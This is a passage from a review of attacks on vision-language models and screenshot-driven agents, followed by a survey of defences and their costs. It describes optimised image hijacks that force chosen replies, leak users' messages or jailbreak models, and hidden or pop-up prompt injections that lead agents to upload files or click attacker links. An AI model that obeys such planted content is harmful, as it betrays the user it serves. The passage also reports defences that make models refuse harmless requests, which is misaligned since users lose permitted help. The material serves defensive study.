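The planted image has to work whatever the user asks. It also has to look ordinary, because a user who expects an invoice and sees coloured static is unlikely to upload it.

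### Why a picture can act as an instruction

The language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's question and the picture as one sequence of tokens. Each token of its answer can depend on everything before it, including words in the picture. Markers show where each turn begins, but the picture is usually inside the user's turn, so they don't separate a stranger's words from the user's. Developers train models to put the user's wishes above text from other sources, but this training only gives the models a tendency to do so.

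Ignoring all writing in pictures would not solve the problem, because users sometimes want the model to act on that writing. Someone may photograph the assembly instructions for a shelf and ask what to do next, or upload a form and ask the model to fill it in as the form directs. The model has to infer what the user wants to decide whether to describe a sentence or follow it.

The software around the model can make this worse. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by the browser company Brave in October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib examined browsers with built-in AI assistants. They trace the weaknesses they found to browsers mixing web content with the user's request in the prompt while letting the model act with the user's logged-in accounts.

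### Behaviour matching

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied how much control an optimised image can give an attacker. They imagined an assistant that reads private messages and carries out any commands the model writes, so that anyone who controlled the model's text would also control the assistant's actions. They attacked a 2023 version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat.

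Their method, *behaviour matching*, starts with a rule that gives the reply the attacker wants for any message a user might type. The attacker applies the rule to thousands of ordinary messages, then uses projected gradient descent to find one image that makes all the resulting replies likely. With x for the image, u for a user's message, B(u) for the wanted reply and f for the model, the attacker minimises

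∑ L(f(x, u), B(u))

where the sum runs over all the messages.

An image can leak text the attacker has never seen, because the target reply can depend on the user's message. Such leaks are difficult with a fixed target like VMA's. The attacker pairs messages they know with replies that repeat them, and optimises the image on these pairs so that it makes the model copy whatever the user typed.

Bailey and colleagues tested four kinds of control:

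- **Chosen output.** The model answers every message with the same sentence, which sends the user to the attacker's website. Only an exact match counted.
- **Leaked context.** The model writes a command that would email the user's message to the attacker. The command had to be valid and contain the whole message.
- **Jailbreak.** The model complies with harmful requests. The researchers judged the answers by hand.
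- **False belief.** The model answers as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

Writing thousands of example replies for the false belief would be hard, so the researchers typed the false claim in front of each message and recorded the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token. They then optimised the image to produce the same probabilities without the typed claim. The probabilities carry more information than the replies, because the claim leaves the answers to most questions unchanged.

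### What the image could control

These are the percentages that succeeded on messages the researchers had not used to build the image, with budgets on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Input | Chosen output | Leaked context | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Optimised image, ε = 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Optimised image, ε = 4 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| Optimised image, ε = 8 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
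| Optimised image, ε = 16 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| Optimised image, ε = 32 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Optimised image, no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
| GCG text suffix | 13.5 | 0 | 82 | – |

Pixel changes of 4 out of 255 were enough for the first three attacks. The false belief needed much larger changes. With ε = 8 it affected one of the 20 test questions, and the 85 per cent result comes from an image with no limit on the changes. Where it worked, the belief carried over to related questions. For instance, the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

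The jailbreak worked less well when changes to the image were unlimited than when they were kept small. The model often wrote one of the agreeable openings used as targets and then stopped, so Bailey and colleagues suggest that the image had been fitted too closely to those openings.

The comparison with GCG, a text attack, favours images, but by less than the reported scores indicate. When the goal was to make the model output a chosen sentence, most replies to the text attack contained that sentence followed by a few stray tokens, so the exact-match rule counted them as failures. When the gowas a jailbreak, the text suffix did better than both the image with ε = 4 and the image with no limit on its perturbation.

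The attacker may control only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. The researchers therefore also optimised square patches, with no limit on the pixel changes inside them. A patch that covered 7 per cent of the image, in a fixed position, forced the chosen output 95 per cent of the time but leaked the message only 4 per cent of the time. One that covered 20 per cent raised the leak rate to 92 per cent.

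A patch that could appear anywhere in the image had to be far larger. One covering half the image forced the chosen output 98 per cent of the time but never made the model leak the message. Like UltraBreak's images, these moving patches developed recognisable shapes, including words from the target sentence.

Most of these attacks started from a picture of the Eiffel Tower. To check whether the choice of picture mattered much, Bailey and colleagues repeated the leak attack on five photographs picked at random from the ImageNet dataset. This time the model had to repeat the message between randomly chosen words instead of inside an email command. With ε = 32, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

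The leak results do not yet show that an attacker could steal a mailbox. The leaked texts were single instructions of the kind people type to a chatbot, not long documents or email histories, and no real assistant carried out the commands.

The images also failed to transfer to other models. An image built on LLaVA never produced the chosen output on BLIP-2, another open model, and one built on BLIP-2 never produced it on LLaVA. An image built on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2, even though the researchers had picked the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2. They hoped that larger groups of models would help, but Schaeffer and colleagues later found no transfer from groups of eight.

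### Optimised pixels or planted words

An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by writing the instruction in the image as ordinary text, as in a typographic prompt, but people can read this text too unless the attacker hides it.

| What the attacker plants | What the attacker needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixels | The target's weights or a close copy, and computing time | Almost nobody, if the changes are small |
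| Faint or tiny text | A model that reads text people overlook | Someone who enlarges the image or raises its contrast |
| Plainly visible text | A place where the model will look | Anyone watching the screen |

Optimised images are harder to build against agents that operate a computer. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that take screenshots and write mouse and keyboard commands. An attacker could place their optimised patches in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post. A patch had to keep working after the agent's software shrank the screenshot and marked the buttons on it, and had to make the model write a complete set of commands in the right format. The researchers report that the patches worked with requests and screen layouts not used in the optimisation, and when the agent encountered a patch partway through a task.

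This attack required the model's weights. *AgentHijack* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in isolated environments. A patch can lead to real commands on a computer, but only if the attacker has trained the patch for that model and for the rules that turn the model's text into actions.

An optimised image doesn't have to contain an instruction. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes an attack that makes an agent pick the attacker's item on a page instead of the one that best fits the user's request. For example, a user who asked for the cheapest kettle might get a different one. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not obviously help, because this attack doesn't use any.

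Hiding text in an image takes much less effort. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in everyday photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, a pre-2025 model, with only black-box access. Their best configuration succeeded up to 64 per cent of the time while meeting limits on how visible the text could be. An attacker who had to guess which configuration to use would do worse.

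Chaikin and Sahib showed the same weakness in a product people were using. They hid instructions in a web page as text too faint for a person to notice. When a user took a screenshot of the page with the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser and asked about it, the assistant followed the hidden instructions, using the browser's tools. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October.

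Comet's code is not public, so it is unclear whether that attack went through visual tokens. The browser may have used a separate program to extract the text from the screenshot. If so, the backbone received ordinary text tokens, and the picture only hid the words from the user.

Visible planted text can work when the user isn't watching. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, note that people would easily spot most of their planted messages, but they assume the user has handed over the task and left. Making planted content look more realistic may not help it fool the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that operate phone apps and found that all were vulnerable, but that more realistic planted content was not more likely to succeed.

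### Rates on agents that work from screenshots

Cao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built one of the broader tests, with 306 cases on working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger. In each case the user gave the agent a harmless task, and the page contained a visible instruction, such as to find a file with bank details and upload it. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

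Agents with access to the whole computer completed the attacker's task in up to 51 per cent of cases, and agents confined to a browser in up to 100 per cent. These are the highest rates on particular platforms, not averages. The browser figure is weak evidence about images, because the planted text was also in the page's code, where some browser agents could read it directly. Attacks were more likely to succeed when the planted task resembled the user's own.

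In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the visual route alone, because the text of their pop-ups appeared only in the screenshot. They tested two agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The pop-ups looked like ordinary security checks, sign-in notices or permission requests, but their buttons led to the attacker's page or file.

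With no defences, the attack succeeded in 92.0 per cent of 540 runs on the screenshot agent and 89.3 per cent on the other agent. A run counted as a success if the agent requested the attacker's file, typed something into the attacker's sign-in form or granted the permission. People click on such notices too, so the test resembles phishing more than a hidden command, and part of the success rate may reflect how convincing the notices were.

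Readable pop-ups also transferred to other models far better than optimised pixels did. The researchers refined some pages on Qwen3-VL-8B and reused them on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average success rates ranged from 84 to 95 per cent, depending on the model and the type of agent.

Commercial models can be much more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes two tests. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, refining its attacks as it went. In the browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, using attacks it had developed on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards inspect incoming material for injections and, in the browser test, also check the agent's proposed actions.

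These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded. The numbers in brackets show how many scenarios were broken at least once. All four models used their reasoning mode.

| Model | Computer, no safeguards | Computer, safeguards | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50 (6) | 1.93 (5) | 6.04 (18) | 0.09 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 (4) | 1.46 (4) | 0.28 (2) | 0 (0) |
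| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 (1) | 0.18 (1) | 2.09 (7) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 (2) | 0.07 (2) | 2.64 (10) | 0 (0) |

The rates for Fable 5.1 include some responses from an older Claude model, which answers when a separate safety classifier blocks a request. In the browser test without safeguards, this happened in about 16 per cent of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 12 per cent of the attempts that involved an older model and in under 1 per cent of the rest.

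The improvement over 2026 is large. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card reported that a single attempt to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If that test also had 14 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 11 of them without safeguards and 8 with them, compared with 2 for Fable 5.1. The attacker may have changed between the two tests, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

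A low success rate also depends on how strong the attacker is. In Anthropic's text-based coding tests, training the automated attacker for longer raised its success rate against Fable 5.1 without safeguards from 9 to 57 per cent. All the successes in the harder test came through the older model. Anthropic reports no computer-use results for the stronger attacker.

It is unclear whether screens are a weaker point than text. On a separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan collected from public competitions, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, with a 4.1 per cent chance that one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding. The order was reversed in the tests with the automated attacker. Neither these tests nor the browser test separates planted pictures from ordinary text on a page, and Anthropic doesn't report a rate for optimised images.

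Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found that Anthropic published prompt injection tests for computer and browser use. OpenAI published one test, which covered connections to outside services, and Google published none. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

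### Attacks outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from tests in which researchers attacked their own accounts, imitation websites or isolated machines. Comet is a real product, but Chaikin and Sahib showed only that an attack was possible, not that anyone had suffered one. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) also describes only a demonstration, in which security researchers used an image file to show that coding assistants could expose sensitive data.

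Evidence of criminal use involves text rather than images. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. This shows that someone attempted the attack, but not that any agent paid. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

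Criminals have good reason to prefer text for now, because optimised images transfer poorly between models. Images could become more attractive where many people run the same open-weight model as an agent, because an attacker could optimise a single image on a downloaded copy and use it against all of them.

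## Defences and their costs

A defence can act on the input before the model reads it, in the prompt, in the weights, during generation, or on the finished answer. Where it acts limits which attacks it can stop. Cleaning an image's pixels may remove an optimised pattern but leaves a sentence written in the image readable. A filter on the answer can catch harmful instructions however the request arrived, but it will miss a false description of an image if the description sounds innocent.

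Defences use computing time, make the model refuse some honest requests or worsen its ordinary answers. *Steering Away from Harm* (2024) argues that preprocessing inputs, adversarial training and checking responses often need too many resources for real use.

### Cleaning the image

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. DiffPure uses one to clean an image before the VLM reads it. The program first mixes the image x with random noise η:

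x′ = √(1 − s²) · x + s · η

The number s sets the noise strength. With s = 0.5, the program multiplies the image by 0.87 and adds noise at half strength. The noise masks fine patterns, including optimised ones, and the diffusion model reconstructs a clean picture from what is left.

Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 on the images they had optimised against MiniGPT-4. With an ordinary picture, 34.8% of outputs on their 1,225 text openings were toxic.

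| Image | Not cleaned | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| ε = 32 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| ε = 64 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

At ε = 64, DiffPure reduced toxic outputs from 67.2 per cent to between 29.9 and 39.3 per cent, about the level of an ordinary picture. It did worse on the image with the smallest changes (ε = 16), where the attack had added 18.8 percentage points. The lightest noise left 15.0 of those points in place, and the heaviest left 13.3. Only the noise level s = 0.5 came within three points of the ordinary picture every time.

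Qi and colleagues describe all three noise levels as effective, but this overstates the results for ε = 16. A third party would use small changes like these to keep a planted image inconspicuous. With one image per budget, it is hard to say why more noise sometimes worked less well.

DiffPure can't remove a request written legibly in the picture. It adds noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which erases only the details that the noise hid. Large dark letters survive this, along with everything else a person can see. The diffusion model has also learned from pictures that contain writing, so nothing in its training would lead it to treat a sentence as damage. Noise heavy enough to destroy the letters would also destroy the text on an invoice.

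DiffPure runs a second large network on every image, and its reconstruction of the image may alter details the user needs, such as digits. The test measured toxicity but not accuracy on tasks that depend on such details. DiffPure also protects a service only if the operator installs it, and someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

### Hardening the encoder

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the picture. The developer repeatedly searches for the small change to a training image that does the most damage, then trains the network to resist it. For a vision encoder E, one way to state the goal is to find a new encoder E′ that gives

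min over E′ of E[ max over δ of ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖² ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the outer E[ ] is the average over images. The hardened encoder should give an altered picture nearly the same vectors that the old encoder gave the original. The connector and the backbone can then stay as they are.

Qi and colleagues were pessimistic about adversarial training for VLMs. They considered it to require too much computation for models of this size, and most such methods assume a fixed list of classes, while a VLM generates free text. Both objections are weaker if the developer trains only the encoder. In the models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder held less than a fifth of the weights, and the training goal above compares vectors, so it doesn't need a list of classes.

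Their remaining objection still holds. The training only covers changes up to ε, and a malicious user doesn't need to keep the changes small. Hardening therefore works better against planted images than against jailbreaks. It doesn't protect against legible text in images. Some recent models also have no separate encoder to harden.

### Turning the picture into text

If images make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, a system could answer without the images. ECSO, introduced in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), does this when it detects a possible problem. The paper tested five open VLMs on 1,110 harmful typed requests from VLSafe, a dataset that pairs each request with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. With the pictures, four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20 per cent of the time, but without them all five came close to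 100 per cent. This effect is larger than the one a blank image later had on LLaVA-1.5.

The models were also good at judging answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified more than 95 per cent of 1,000 of its own answers as safe or unsafe. ECSO combines the two observations:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. It reads its own answer and judges whether it is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
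3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM describes the image. It sees the user's question while doing so, so that it can include the relevant details.
4. It answers again from the question and the description, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

A phrase drawn in the picture becomes typed words in the description, and the backbone has learned to refuse those.

On eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48 to 90 per cent when the picture contained the drawn phrase, and from 49 to 86 per cent when it also contained a generated scene. (The paper gives both starting averages as about 32 per cent, but its per-category figures average 48 and 49, which also match its reported gains.) On VLSafe, the share rose by 71 points to 91.8 per cent.

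About 65 of the 71 points that ECSO gained on VLSafe came from parts of the procedure other than removing the image, such as the self-check and the instruction to be ethical. LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave harmless answers to 85.6 per cent of the requests when the image was left in at the last step. Leaving it in reduced safety more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful words are in the image.

ECSO's drawbacks seemed small. On three tests of ordinary abilities, the models wrongly flagged at most 4.6 per cent of requests, and their scores hardly changed. Each request needs one extra pass to check the answer, and a flagged request needs two more. Gou and colleagues add that ECSO depends on the backbone's own ability to refuse, so it can't protect a model whose backbone has little of that ability.

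A later test found a much larger loss of accuracy. *ReFrame* (Jiang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) applied ECSO to GPT-4.1 on university-level questions with pictures. Accuracy fell from 35 to 5 per cent in mathematics, from 33 to 7 per cent in physics and from 45 to 7 per cent in computer science. A short description is a poor substitute for a diagram, but ECSO is supposed to convert an image to text only after flagging an answer. With the false alarm rates of 2024, accuracy could have fallen by only a few points. Either the check flagged most of the answers, or this version of ECSO worked differently, for example by converting every image.

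ECSO also did little against MML, which disguises words in a picture. When the words were mirrored, ECSO raised GPT-4.1's safety score from 23 to 33 out of 100 but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's from 35 to 23.

### Rewriting the request

Jiang and colleagues propose a defence, also called ReFrame, that decides case by case whether to pass the image to the main model. It needs no access to that model's internals. A small VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B by default, first reads the request and the image and writes two notes. One describes what the user seems to want and what would be harmful about helping. The other describes the harmless part of the task and what the image shows. The same VLM then uses both notes to write a new prompt. If it found no problem, it keeps the original task and usually the image. Otherwise, it removes the disguise and the harmful aim and writes a prompt for safe help on the same topic.

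In tests of ReFrame on five sets of requests, GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average safety score rose to 98 on all three models, from 62 on GPT-4.1, 74 on Gemini-3-Flash and 69 on Qwen3.5-Flash. Most of the gain came from the two versions of MML. Usefulness scores also rose, to between 94 and 96.

ReFrame can change the user's question, so a high usefulness score doesn't always mean that the user got what they asked for. One of the test sets, MOSSBench, contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse. In a published example from it, a user asked for ideas for decorating a child's study area, and the photograph showed a desk with a grenade-shaped ornament. ReFrame withheld the photograph and asked the main model for decorations suitable for children that don't resemble weapons. The answer may be helpful, but the main model wrote it without seeing the room.

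On ordinary tasks, GPT-4.1's average accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent, mostly because of one test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the rewritten prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 36 per cent on that test, where guessing should give about 50. Many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, and the rewritten prompt may have corrected that. In the three university subjects, accuracy changed by at most 3.3 points, which would be two questions out of 60.

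ReFrame added 0.84 seconds per request on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with 1.50 seconds for ECSO. ReFrame's weak point is its small VLM. If that model misreads the picture, it may pass on a harmful request or remove details that an honest user needed.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

AdaShield puts an instruction before the user's message that tells the model to check both the image and the text for harmful intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally. The static version uses one handwritten instruction. In the adaptive version, a separate language model uses a few harmful examples to rewrite the instruction into a set of instructions suited to different attacks, and AdaShield picks the one that best fits each new request. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), AdaShield can leave the instruction out when a request resembles none of the examples, to avoid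 needless refusals. This might also leave the model unprotected against a new kind of attack.

In *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tests on six open VLMs, MM-SafetyBench requests succeeded on average 22 per cent of the time without a defence, 3.5 per cent with the static instruction and 2 per cent with the adaptive one. The handwritten static instruction provided nearly all of the benefit. *MMJ-Bench* tested AdaShield only against attacks that put the request into the picture, which AdaShield was designed to stop. An instruction makes the model more likely to refuse, but it does not change an optimised pattern in the image.

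Jiang and colleagues tested newer models with Self-Reminder, a similar defence that adds a safety reminder to the prompt. It raised GPT-4.1's safety score on mirrored MML requests from 23 to 56, but Gemini-3-Flash's only from 35 to 40 and Qwen3.5-Flash's only from 35 to 39. It also lowered the usefulness of GPT-4.1's answers to the harmless MOSSBench requests from 84 to 78. Some of the protection may come from a general readiness to refuse, since *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that system prompts mainly shift a text model's refusal threshold.

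### Safety examples and preference data

A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests that involve pictures. This defence remains in the weights when someone downloads them, but a white-box attacker can still optimise against the trained model.

VLGuard is a set of about 3,000 requests with reference answers, covering both safe and unsafe combinations of image and text. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on these requests, one with VLGuard's answers and the other with answers generated with ECSO. The copy trained on ECSO's answers was safer. Running ECSO on the original model was safer still in most categories, so the training didn't fully reproduce ECSO's safety benefit.

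Training on VLGuard can cause severe over-refusal, as it did in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 in the blank-image study suggest why. Given only typed requests, the version trained with VLGuard examples refused many more harmful and harmless requests than the other version did, but its d′ was slightly lower (0.96 compared with 1.11). The examples made the model much more likely to refuse typed requests, but no better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. They may help more with harmful pictures, which that test didn't include.

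SPA-VL is a larger dataset for preference training. It pairs each image and question with a better and a worse answer, and covers 53 subcategories of harm. A common way to use such pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). With a⁺ for the better answer, a⁻ for the worse one, p for the model in training and p₀ for the original model, DPO minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( p(a⁺) / p₀(a⁺) ) − log( p(a⁻) / p₀(a⁻) ) ] )

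where σ is the S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The loss falls when training makes the better answer more likely than it was, relative to the worse one.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, used data from SPA-VL to train four recent open VLMs with DPO. The share of harmless answers on SPA-VL's own harmful test requests reached 98 to 100 per cent. They also ran XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, and three tests of general ability with images:

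| Model | XSTest, correct behaviour | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 87.8 → 74.7 | 61.1 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.2 → 77.1 | 66.3 → 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.5 → 86.9 | 67.9 → 45.0 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | 89.6 → 85.0 | 59.5 → 45.8 |

If Qwen3.5-2B refused every unsafe prompt after training, its score of 74.7 means it also refused 114 of the 250 safe ones. The losses in general ability are so large that the training itself may have gone badly, and a more careful developer might see smaller losses. On the two smaller models, DPO even reduced the share of safe answers on AdvBench from about 99 to 91 per cent.

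### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

A defence that acts during generation can interrupt a model that has begun to comply, whereas the representation-shift correction intervenes only once, just before the first token. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) describes two other methods. HiddenDetect only reads the model's state, comparing the backbone's internal vectors with a refusal direction. CoCA measures how a safety instruction changes the next-token probabilities and uses the difference to adjust them.

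SafeRI, the defence that Ma and colleagues propose, monitors every token. It adds two small parts to a frozen VLM. The *recogniser* reads the backbone's last internal vector at each step and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. The *adapter* is a set of small matrices that change how the backbone writes. For one of the backbone's weight matrices W, it has the form

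W′ = W + g · k · BA

where A and B are the trained matrices, k is a constant and g is a switch. While g = 0, the model behaves exactly as it did before. If the recogniser's estimate exceeds 0.8, g becomes 1 for the next eight tokens, and the count starts again whenever the estimate exceeds 0.8 during that time. The correction takes effect one token late, because the backbone has already computed the current token's probabilities when the recogniser reads its state.

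The researchers trained both parts on harmful answers from SPA-VL, each cut off just before its first risky words. The recogniser learned to flag that point, and the adapter learned to continue from it with a brief turn away from the harmful answer and a safe ending. For Qwen3.5-9B, the recogniser has 8,194 parameters and the adapter about six million.

The researchers compared SafeRI with the same adapter left on all the time. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better:

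| Qwen3.5-9B | HADES | XSTest | MSSBench | Average of five safety tests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.9 | 90.5 | 52.3 | 86.6 | 67.9 |
| SafeRI | 98.3 | 90.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 67.6 |
| Adapter always on | 100 | 81.3 | 66.1 | 89.4 | 60.4 |

The switch preserved most of the model's usefulness. SafeRI did not lower the XSTest score and barely reduced general ability, while leaving the adapter on lowered those scores by 9.2 and 7.4 points, respectively. Results on other models were more mixed. On Llama3.2-Vision-11B, SafeRI lowered the XSTest score from 89.6 to 85.5.

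The gain in safety was modest, partly because the unchanged model already handled most of these requests well. The exception is MSSBench, which pairs a question with pictures that make it safe or unsafe to answer. A model that ignored the picture would score 50, so 56.9 is still poor. The adapter did considerably better when it was always on.

SafeRI is also sensitive to its settings. Keeping the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of 8 removed the safety gain. Ma and colleagues chose the settings largely on the same tests they report, which may make the result look better than it is. However, three training runs with the chosen settings gave nearly identical averages.

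On 20 harmful requests, an answer took 8.9 seconds with SafeRI and 7.5 without, even though SafeRI's answers were shorter. Between 4 and 8 per cent of SafeRI's activations were false alarms.

### Checking the finished answer

An output guard is a model that reads the VLM's answer and decides whether the user may see it. A typed question, a drawn sentence, a cipher made of symbols and an optimised pattern of pixels can all lead to the same harmful instructions, and the guard reads only those instructions. Its developer can therefore train it on text alone and need not anticipate each new way of hiding a request in a picture.

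Azulay and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a very small guard model, on answers to their visual cipher. The guard flagged most of the compliant answers as unsafe or controversial and rarely flagged refusals. They attribute the misses partly to the guard's small size and partly to judges mislabelling some answers as compliant.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one attack, and the guard only had to tell instructions for a crime from a refusal, which is the easiest distinction it has to make. Recognising that a chemistry lesson or a crime novel is harmless, and letting it through, is harder.

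False alarms matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 produces a harmful answer. A guard that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will then flag about one harmful answer and 100 harmless ones in every 10,000 requests. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) reports that defences that classify inputs or outputs often flag harmless material.

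Classifiers also differ in how much of the same text they flag. Qi and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors on the same outputs from MiniGPT-4. With the adversarial image optimised at ε = 64, one flagged 67 per cent and the other 61 per cent. With an ordinary picture, they flagged 35 and 29 per cent.

An output guard is itself a neural network, so an attacker can search for its mistakes as well. Checking the answer only once it is complete makes the user wait, but checking it as the model writes it may let the user see the beginning of something harmful. Because the guard looks for harmful content, it is also poorly suited to catching prompt injections, which often ask for something harmless in itself.

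### Attackers who know the defence

Most tests of defences are static, which means that the attacks existed before the defence or ignored it. In an *adaptive evaluation*, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack with that in mind. If ASR(A, D) is the success rate of attack A against defence D, a static test measures ASR(A₀, D) for some existing attack A₀. An adaptive evaluation tries to find

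max over A of ASR(A, D)

which can't be lower than the static figure and may be far higher. Nobody can try every attack, so even an adaptive evaluation gives only a lower limit. A weak search can make a vulnerable system look robust, as it did with Vicuna in 2023.

Almost none of the results for these defences come from adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the defence in mind. Qi and colleagues optimised their images against MiniGPT-4 without DiffPure, and warn that attacks designed for DiffPure might defeat it. The tests of ECSO, AdaShield and ReFrame used existing attacks, and Jiang and colleagues state that ReFrame is not guaranteed to stop adaptive ones. The small guard model was tested on answers to an attack designed without the guard in place.

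Ma and colleagues also tested SafeRI against PAIR, an automated attack in which a language model rewrites a request after seeing how the target responds. PAIR uses no information about SafeRI's design. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on about a quarter of the requests with or without SafeRI, and the two rates differed by only 1.3 percentage points. On the fixed HADES requests, by contrast, SafeRI had cut unsafe answers from 5.1 to 1.7 per cent.

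Anthropic's tests of its agents show a similar difference. With Claude Fable 5, the safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that succeeded without them in the browser test, which reused older attacks, but fewer than a quarter in the computer-use test, where the attacker adapted. The browser safeguards were also more extensive, so the attacker's ability to adapt may not explain the whole difference.

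### Comparing and combining the layers

| Defence | Attacks it can reach | Access needed | Usefulness lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Optimised pixels | Input | Perhaps fine detail; not measured | One model from 2023, static |
| ECSO | Requests in pictures, some typed requests | Input and output | Almost none in one study, severe in another | Several models, static, conflicting |
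| ReFrame | Disguised requests in text or pictures | Input, plus a second VLM | May change the user's question | Five recent models, large gains, static |
| AdaShield | Requests in pictures | Prompt | Probably some over-refusal | Six models from 2023 and 2024, static |
| VLGuard, SPA-VL | Requests like those in the training data | Weights | Often heavy over-refusal; general ability with DPO | Several models; clearer on costs than on benefits |
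| SafeRI | Attacks that lead to a harmful answer | Weights and every step of generation | Little on average | Four recent models, small gains, almost none against PAIR |
| Output guard | Attacks that lead to a harmful answer | Output | False alarms and delay | One attack, static |

Because these defences miss different attacks, an operator may want several. Suppose safety training stops 90 per cent of attempts and an output guard catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers that remain. One attempt in 100 will then succeed, provided the guard's failures are independent of the model's. An attacker who can keep trying will look for requests that get past both, so the true rate is probably higher. Adding defences also blocks more harmless requests. Two layers that each block 3 per cent of them can together block nearly 6 per cent.

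## What reported success rates mean and how current models fare

In 2026 two research groups tested FigStep, the attack that draws a request as text in a picture, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Azulay and colleagues found that a single attempt succeeded on 4 per cent of requests. *Jailbreak Connectivity*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, reported a rate of 20 per cent. Both figures may be right, because the groups used different requests and judges.

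### One attack on one model, two rates

Azulay and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench. Zhang and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench and AdvBench, sorted the requests into 13 areas and gave each area equal weight. Many models answer freely in some of these areas, such as financial advice and political lobbying. FigStep succeeded on 32 per cent of the financial requests and 7 per cent of those about illegal activity. On illegal activity alone, the two groups' results are only about three points apart.

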